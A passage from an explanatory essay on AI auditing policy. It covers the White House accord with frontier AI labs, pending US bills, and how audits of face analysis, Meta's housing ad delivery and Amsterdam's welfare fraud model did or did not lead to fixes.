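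The government has not published the framework it uses for these reviews. A group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to release it in September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The government can reasonably keep the test questions secret, but it is harder to justify withholding what it tests for and what it does with a bad result. Without that information, the public can't tell whether a model passed a demanding review or was merely submitted 30 days early.

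Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress for compulsory checks. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stricter state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
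- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of them is law, and Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that technological change has made the House AI task force's recommendations obsolete.

### The White House accord

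On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with Trump. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, give an internal team the authority to deal with problems, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent committee of its board review the results.

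The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and no one announced any means of enforcing it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation, although the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

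At first the accord had no deadlines either, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

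Awkwardly, the companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before they have written the standards the auditors will apply. An auditor could use that month to learn how the company works or to criticise the draft standards. But an auditor that helps to write the standards would later be checking its own work.

Supporters see the accord as a first step. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do", and stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. Amodei, who has called for slower development, also called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump argued that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, a fair point about the shortage of expertise that also applies to the auditors the companies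 have just promised to hire.

The accord could at least produce results quickly. An auditor hired in December 2026 would start about a year before the first audits under Illinois's law. The accord could also bring auditors into companies such as Meta and Google, which have published less about their work with outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI may have less to do, because outside evaluators already work in their offices and might count as auditors under the accord, which doesn't define the term.

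Desai's (2026) main complaint, in *Schellman CEO*, is that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A company might hire a firm that had helped to design its safety controls, or limit the assessment to risks the company had already dealt with. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the assessors' work.

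Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and rules that favoured accredited assessors would bring it business. Such rules could also exclude some of the people who know the models best, because specialist evaluators such as METR built their reputations on research, not accreditation. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks. The objection seems right despite Desai's commercial interest, since anyone can check whether a one-page document contains these definitions.

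Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and has no such product to sell, goes further. He told NPR that the only way to reduce the risks was "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers. On this view, better definitions would improve the audits, but companies could still ignore them.

Some candidate standards already exist. METR, Transluce, AVERI and other evaluators founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, forbids tying an evaluator's pay to the result. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out how to analyse a developer's internal incidents and assess whether its agents could do serious harm undetected. The accountants' body AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company offer a package that combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.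 People who carry out or sell assessments wrote all three, and the accord does not oblige the six companies to use any of them.

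## What happens after an audit finds a fault

Suppose auditors report that a bank's loan-scoring software marks older applicants down by nine points. The bank may later claim that an audit took place, that it found a fault, that the developer fixed the fault, or that the software now harms fewer people. These claims need different evidence, but companies and regulators often present evidence for one as if it established the next.

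| Claim | Evidence it needs | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| An audit took place | An independent assessor's report against stated criteria | The signed report |
| It found a fault | A result that others can repeat | A second team also finds the nine-point gap |
| Someone fixed the fault | A new test of the version in use, with cases the developer hasn't seen | New pairs of applications score within two points of each other |
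| The system harms people less | Outcomes for the people affected, compared with what would have happened without the audit | The bank refuses fewer older people who would have repaid |

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the audit, so people usually compare the system before and after it, but any difference may have other causes. Suppose the bank refused 30% of applicants over 60 in the year before the audit and 24% in the year after. If the economy improved and refusals of younger applicants also fell, from 20% to 14%, the gap between the groups is still ten points and the repair may have achieved nothing.

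Chance can also produce apparent improvement. Hiring software that treats men and women equally still has roughly a 15% chance of failing the four-fifths rule when 100 of each apply. If auditors test 100 such tools, about 15 will fail. If they test those 15 again on new applicants, about 13 will pass, even though nobody has changed them. A regulator that re-tests only the failures should therefore expect some improvement even if the audits have no effect.

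On social media, the content changes too. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that audits started a few days apart may reach different findings simply because different videos have become popular. Unless the first auditors publish the videos they saw, nobody can later tell whether TikTok changed its algorithm or its users changed what they posted.

### The face-analysis re-test

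One of the best-known attempts to measure how well companies fixed a fault followed Gender Shades, an audit of software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. In May 2017 its auditors tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, on photographs of members of parliament with a range of skin tones. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The auditors sent the companies their findings that December and named them publicly in February 2018.

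*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
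| Megvii (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

Amazon's and Kairos's products made no errors on lighter-skinned men, so each product's gap in error rates between these men and darker-skinned women equals its error rate for the women. Amazon's product misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women.

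This is good evidence that the three named companies improved their products on this test. The re-test was independent, and the auditors had not given the companies the photographs, although the published paper contained enough information to rebuild the set. Independence mattered because IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

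The evidence that public naming caused the improvement is weaker. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have started with higher error rates and improved just as quickly as the companies that were named. In 2018 both had lower overall error rates than IBM and Megvii had in 2017. The researchers chose Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit, and Amazon after news that police were using its product, so the selection was not random. A controlled experiment would have tested all the companies first and then publicly named a random selection of them.

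Still, the audit probably at least led the named companies to act sooner. IBM released a new version 66 days after the auditors sent their findings, and Microsoft and Megvii took about 190 days. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates.

It is much less clear that anyone was better off. Guessing a person's sex is a different task from matching a face to a name, which is what police use face recognition for when they look for suspects. When NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. To get more varied data, IBM also collected Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to this use. In June 2020, IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft paused sales to the police. These decisions may have prevented more harm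 than the accuracy improvements did, but they came after nationwide protests for racial equality, so the audit was only partly responsible for them.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Gender Shades set no limit on how large a gap was acceptable. The US government did set one for Meta, after alleging that its algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. Under the 2022 settlement, summarised in the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also dropped an advertising tool and built a Variance Reduction System, which raises or lowers an advertiser's bids to bring the audience closer to a target mix.

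For each advertisement, Meta compares two sets of percentages. One is each group's share of all the ad views among people who match the advertiser's criteria. The other is the group's share of the views of this particular advertisement. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |expected share − actual share|

Suppose women should get 50% of the views but get 58%. Men then get 42% instead of 50%, and the variance is ½ × (8 + 8) = 8%. That is within the settlement's looser limit of 10% but not the stricter one of 5%. The targets set the share of housing advertisements that must fall within each limit. The figures below cover advertisements with at least 300 views and come from two reports titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023 and 2024) by Guidehouse, the consultancy that checks Meta's results.

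| Measure | Target, January–April 2023 | Result | Target, May–August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance within 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, within 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target in both periods, though sometimes narrowly. In another period, Guidehouse put the share of advertisements within the 10% limit for race at 81.3%, against a target of 80.1%. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes because it doesn't ask users their race.

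Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's results matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point, but it calculated them from totals that Meta supplied. It also created artificial data to test Meta's method. In the 2023 exercise, the random noise that Meta adds to protect privacy cut the share of advertisements within the 5% limit from 54% to 33%, so the noise seems more likely to worsen Meta's figures than to improve them. But Guidehouse placed no advertisements of its own and could do little to check whether Meta's counts were right.

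*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system from outside. The researchers bought pairs of identical advertisements for products such as golf and hair care, and labelled one of each pair as a housing advertisement to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate Meta's target mix from the advertisements that used the system, which makes the system look somewhat better than it may be. The fault that the settlement measured still seems to have shrunk.

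Across all 36 pairs, the advertisements that used the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups being compared saw the advertisement less. A landlord with a fixed budget may therefore get a more balanced but smaller audience, without any group seeing more homes. Imana and colleagues avoided this loss by splitting an advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

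The targets leave out other things that matter to people looking for a home:

- **They count views instead of people.** An advertisement that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has equal numbers of views by sex, and so could have a variance of zero.
- **They count every advertisement equally.** Meta could meet the targets with small campaigns and ignore the largest. In a sample of political advertisements, which Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. There is no evidence that Meta exempts large campaigns, but the targets wouldn't reveal it.
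- **They cover only housing.** Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) mentions plans to take the system further, and Meta later applied it voluntarily to job and credit advertisements. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product as a job or credit advertisement, 55–60% of its viewers were Black, compared with 43–44% under the housing label and 60–65% with no label.

The last comparison used only one advertisement, repeated three times, but it suggests that Meta's system did much less where no court was enforcing a numerical target. None of these studies measured whether more Black families or more women found homes. Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department.

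### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam used its power to stop its own system, a model called Smart Check that the city had built to choose which welfare applications investigators should examine. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and left out sex, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the events behind them.

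The city decided that the model would be fair if it wrongly flagged an equal share of each group's applicants. In the first tests, it wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Comparing the share of flags that were wrong would have reversed the finding, since that share was 40% for Dutch applicants and 33% for non-Dutch ones. An auditor who hadn't chosen a definition beforehand could have reported bias against either group.

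The city tried to repair the model by giving some past cases more weight in training and others less, depending on the applicant's nationality. When it repeated the test, most of the difference by nationality had disappeared, so an auditor who stopped there would have concluded that the repair had worked.

In 2023 the city tested the repaired model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people for investigation than the city had intended, and chose them no better than caseworkers did. That November the city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

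Some of the new bias may have been chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men, the 95% interval for the women's rate would run from 2% below the men's to 52% above it. The two accounts also disagree about how the model could be compared with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center says a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, which would make the comparison fairly direct. But Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could compare it only with earlier results.

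The pilot shows why a repair needs to be tested in real use, but it's hard to say whether stopping the pilot reduced harm. Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, and its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on the caseworkers' bias but postponed it several times.

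### How often audits lead to change

These three cases are unusual because somebody measured what happened after the audit. *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined audits by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultancies and governments. It concluded that only some audits lead to the accountability auditors seek, and that effects such as a product redesign, a recall or a ban are "fairly uncommon". It gives no overall rate, because the effects of most academic audits are unclear.

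They found that journalists' audits had the most impact, followed by those of campaign groups, which often go to court. Audits that named a specific company and made a specific demand tended to achieve more than general ones. HireVue, for example, did not announce that it would stop analysing applicants' faces until a privacy group had filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. Critics said the audit HireVue had commissioned was too general to support any particular demand.

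The ranking of journalists above academics is less certain than it looks, because Birhane and colleagues compared two of the most prominent news outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, with hundreds of ordinary academic papers. A sample of ordinary news stories might have done much worse. The researchers also counted some modest effects, such as press coverage, which would make audits look more effective.

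There is also a bias in the other direction. Verma and colleagues point out that the public may never hear of a fault that a company finds in an audit and repairs before release. They also describe two public successes. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool often favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter stopped using it for most image previews. In the Netherlands, DUO, the agency that pays student grants, gave outside auditors documents and data on the algorithm it used to select students for checks. The auditors found that the algorithm had a discriminatory effect, and the students affected got redress. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) names restricted access to data as a frequent obstacle to such work, so DUO's cooperation probably mattered a good deal.

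### What makes a company act

| Lever | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to fix | Obliges the company to reach a stated result | The company can meet the target without helping people |
| Fine | Makes the fault cost money | Paying may be cheaper than fixing |
| Loss of market access | Stops sales or use until the fault is gone | Regulators may hesitate, and users lose the product |
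| Lawsuit | Lets a court stop the system or award compensation | Someone has to know that the system harmed them |
| Purchasing rule | Lets a customer refuse software that fails a test | It affects only sellers that want that customer |
| Insurance | Makes cover dearer or unavailable | Insurers need a record of losses to set a price |
| Publicity | Tells customers and competitors about the fault | Attention fades, and some companies can ignore it |

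A duty to fix a fault seems strongest when it sets a numerical target and a deadline, as it did for Meta. It should generally specify a result instead of a method, because auditors often can't say what the repair should be. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists this among the limits of black-box audits. Without such a duty, a company can decline its auditor's recommendations, as X did with those on systemic risk.

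Fines vary widely. Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data, more than 100 times Meta's $115,054 housing penalty. Meta's revenue in 2022 was about $117 billion, so it took in the amount of the penalty in about half a minute. The rest of the settlement must have mattered far more to Meta than the fine.

Loss of market access is harder to ignore. In the Gujarat experiment, the threat of closure seems to have made the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. But regulators may hesitate to impose such a severe penalty for lesser faults, so a regulator that can only ban a product might do nothing about a nine-point gap between age groups.

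Courts can act quickly when someone brings a case. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction that stopped algorithmic cuts to the benefits of people with developmental disabilities. These people knew that their benefits had fallen. Rejected job applicants and people who never saw a housing advertisement usually have no similar sign that something went wrong, so lawsuits work better for benefits than for hiring or advertising.

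Purchasing rules work well in some older industries. Kun gives the example of Wi-Fi equipment makers, which submit their products for compatibility testing because nobody would buy a device that connects to only some laptops. Buyers notice that fault themselves, but a bank that buys a biased loan scorer may never notice the bias. The bank would need a reason to ask for a bias test, such as a law that makes it liable too. Insurance has the least evidence behind it. An insurer could charge a developer more until it repaired a known fault, but there seem to be few documented cases of this for AI.

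Publicity costs the least and needs no new law. It probably worked on the face-analysis companies partly because the auditors named three competitors at once, and none would have wanted to be the last to improve. Publicity is a poor substitute for a legal duty when customers don't care about the fault or can't go elsewhere, as with a welfare office.

### Paperwork, and reasons not to look

Critics say compulsory audits mainly produce documents. There is plenty of evidence for this. In New York City, weak enforcement let employers publish flawed audits or none, and some DNA laboratories complied with a testing standard without setting any limits on their software.

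A more worrying objection is that mandates may discourage companies from looking for faults, because a written finding can be used against them. Some law firms market their AI audits as "privileged and confidential", according to Birhane and colleagues, which makes it hard to know what the auditors found or whether the client acted on it. Even without a mandate, an official who compared welfare agencies in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and France might conclude that it is safer not to test. Amsterdam tested its model thoroughly, gave journalists the results and got headlines about its failure. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model singled out vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

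But Rotterdam still suspended its model after Lighthouse Reports investigated it, and campaigners are taking the French agency to court. Not testing meant there was no evidence on file for a while, but it also left people exposed to systems that nobody had checked. A mandate could reduce the temptation not to test by penalising a missing test more heavily than a bad result that the owner reports and fixes. New York's hiring law nearly does the opposite, since a bad result can help a rejected applicant sue, while a missing audit usually has no consequence.

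Defenders of mandates reply that even dull paperwork can later serve as evidence for a court or regulator. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that when a public body commissions a one-off audit of a project, a court can assess that audit if someone challenges the project. Judges used this kind of record in the DNA cases. Jin and colleagues report that in *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded software results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories' own studies had validated. In *U.S. v. Lewis*, the court admitted some results and excluded others after a similar check.

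But a judge can be misled by the same paperwork if they treat compliance with a loose standard as a sign that the results are reliable. Whether the documents help depends on what they contain. A judge can compare a sample with a written limit, and an outsider can recalculate Amsterdam's figures from its counts of correct and incorrect flags for each group. US agencies' AI inventories would give a court much less to check, because an official can report a test by choosing an answer from a list.
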